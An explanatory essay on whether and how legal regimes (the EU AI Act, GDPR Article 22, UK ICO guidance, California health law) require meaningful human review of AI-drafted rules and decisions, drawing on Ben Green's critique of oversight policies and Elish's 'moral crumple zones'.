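These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them that July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but if they are intended for public authorities, their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any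 case.

It isn't obvious how Article 14 would apply to a review of proposed rules. If the model that drafts the rules is part of a high-risk system, approving them is probably part of overseeing that system. But an agency could instead draft its rules with a general chatbot and run them in ordinary software. The Act's introductory notes exclude software that follows rules defined solely by people. A rule that a model wrote and an official merely approved hardly fits that description, though an agency would have a reason to argue that it does.

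Data-protection law is concerned first with whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result.

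The UK loosened its version on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that a system allowing most automated decisions with safeguards replaced a general ban with exceptions. Organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, and give them a way to contest the outcome and have a human intervene. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, these provisions apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".

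*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI and Shoosmiths' guide for London's local authorities, points out that human review in UK law both determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is a duty in its own right. This gives organisations an incentive to describe a reviewer's involvement as meaningful, because the special safeguards for automated decisions don't apply if it is. An organisation that passes off a rubber stamp as meaningful review deprives people of both a real review and those safeguards. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

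An exclusion in the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), could make this worse for proposed rules. *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, notes that the ICO wants to interpret "decision" broadly. But according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type, would fall outside the provisions.

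Suppose an official approves a model's draft rule after three seconds, and software applies it to every claim in a file as large as UWV's. If that one approval means a human "set" the rule, the claimants could lose their safeguards. The ICO might well reject this argument, since a benefit claim is very different from a payment card. It would be safer to examine how the human set the rule, and to require the same meaningful involvement in setting a rule as in making a decision.

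Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a competent licensed physician or health professional to deny or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The unfair-competition claim against Cigna relied on this provision. Since 2025, another part of the section has barred software from making such denials itself and required health plans to review their tools' performance periodically. A plan could meet that review requirement by checking the software without testing the doctors.

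Section 1363.5 of the same code is the only provision in the table that clearly applies to rules. It requires health plans to involve practising health professionals in developing the criteria they use to approve or deny care, and to evaluate those criteria at least once a year. If a language model drafted the criteria, experts would still have to take part, but the section doesn't specify how closely they must check the draft.

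California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply to businesses, not public agencies, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The regulations treat a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is fairly demanding, and a doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds wouldn't meet it. But a reviewer can meet all three requirements and still miss most of the errors.

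### Whether to require human oversight at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they can't reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. If he is right, requiring human oversight can do harm by reassuring the public and officials that someone will catch the errors, which makes it easier to adopt flawed systems they would otherwise have resisted.

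An invented example shows how this could happen even with a fairly good reviewer. Without any review, a cautious agency might let a model write only 100 minor rules. If 10% are wrong, 10 wrong rules take effect. With a reviewer who catches half of the errors, the agency feels safe enough to let the model write 500. The error rate is halved, but 25 wrong rules take effect, more than twice as many as without review.

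If the agency would have used the same 500 rules without the reviewer, the reviewer has prevented 25 errors. Green's argument is therefore strongest where a promise of oversight persuades people to accept a system, and weaker where the system would be adopted anyway.

According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on an online forum, Green would require an agency to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. Green also wants evidence that any proposed human oversight works. For rules, that would mean results from tests with planted errors or something similar. Testing every small change would be expensive, so an agency would have to decide which rules matter enough to test.

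In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A control room light had led them to think that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Someone reviewing rules could be misled in the same way by a green tick that means only that a rule's format is valid.

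The official with 300 rules and one day could easily end up in this role. If one of the rules later stops payments to hospital patients, the log will contain the official's name and the time of approval, but perhaps nothing about who set the deadline. At Cigna, the doctors' signatures were on the denial letters, but other people had written the list, designed the scorecards and, according to a former executive, cleared the idea with the legal department. The doctors had their own professional duties, so Elish's account doesn't excuse them entirely. But it is a reason to look at everyone who shaped the review, and the patients did sue the company.

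Human reviewers are still worth keeping because someone has to be able to explain why a rule exists and answer for it, and a model can't lose a medical licence or give evidence under oath. For this to be fair, reviewers need the time and authority to reject a rule, and the managers who control both should be accountable for providing them.

People also need a way to challenge the result, and van Terheyden's appeal shows what a human reviewer can add. One Cigna doctor signed the denial and another upheld it, but the outside doctor opened the record and reached the right answer. The appeal settled only van Terheyden's own bill, though. When an appeal exposes a bad rule, the organisation should also correct the rule and review the cases of the other people it affected, most of whom will never have appealed.

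Reviewers also know things that nobody has written down. The expert at UWV knew that the first kind of block never belongs on a rejected claim, and nobody could have learned this from the model or the log. Green's institutional evaluation would also need such people, at least to decide which rules are wrong.

Most of these reasons are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. An agency could keep its reviewers and still have to prove that they catch errors under their actual working conditions. If it wanted 300 rules approved in a day, it would have to plant errors among them and show that its officials can find the errors when they spend 96 seconds on each rule.
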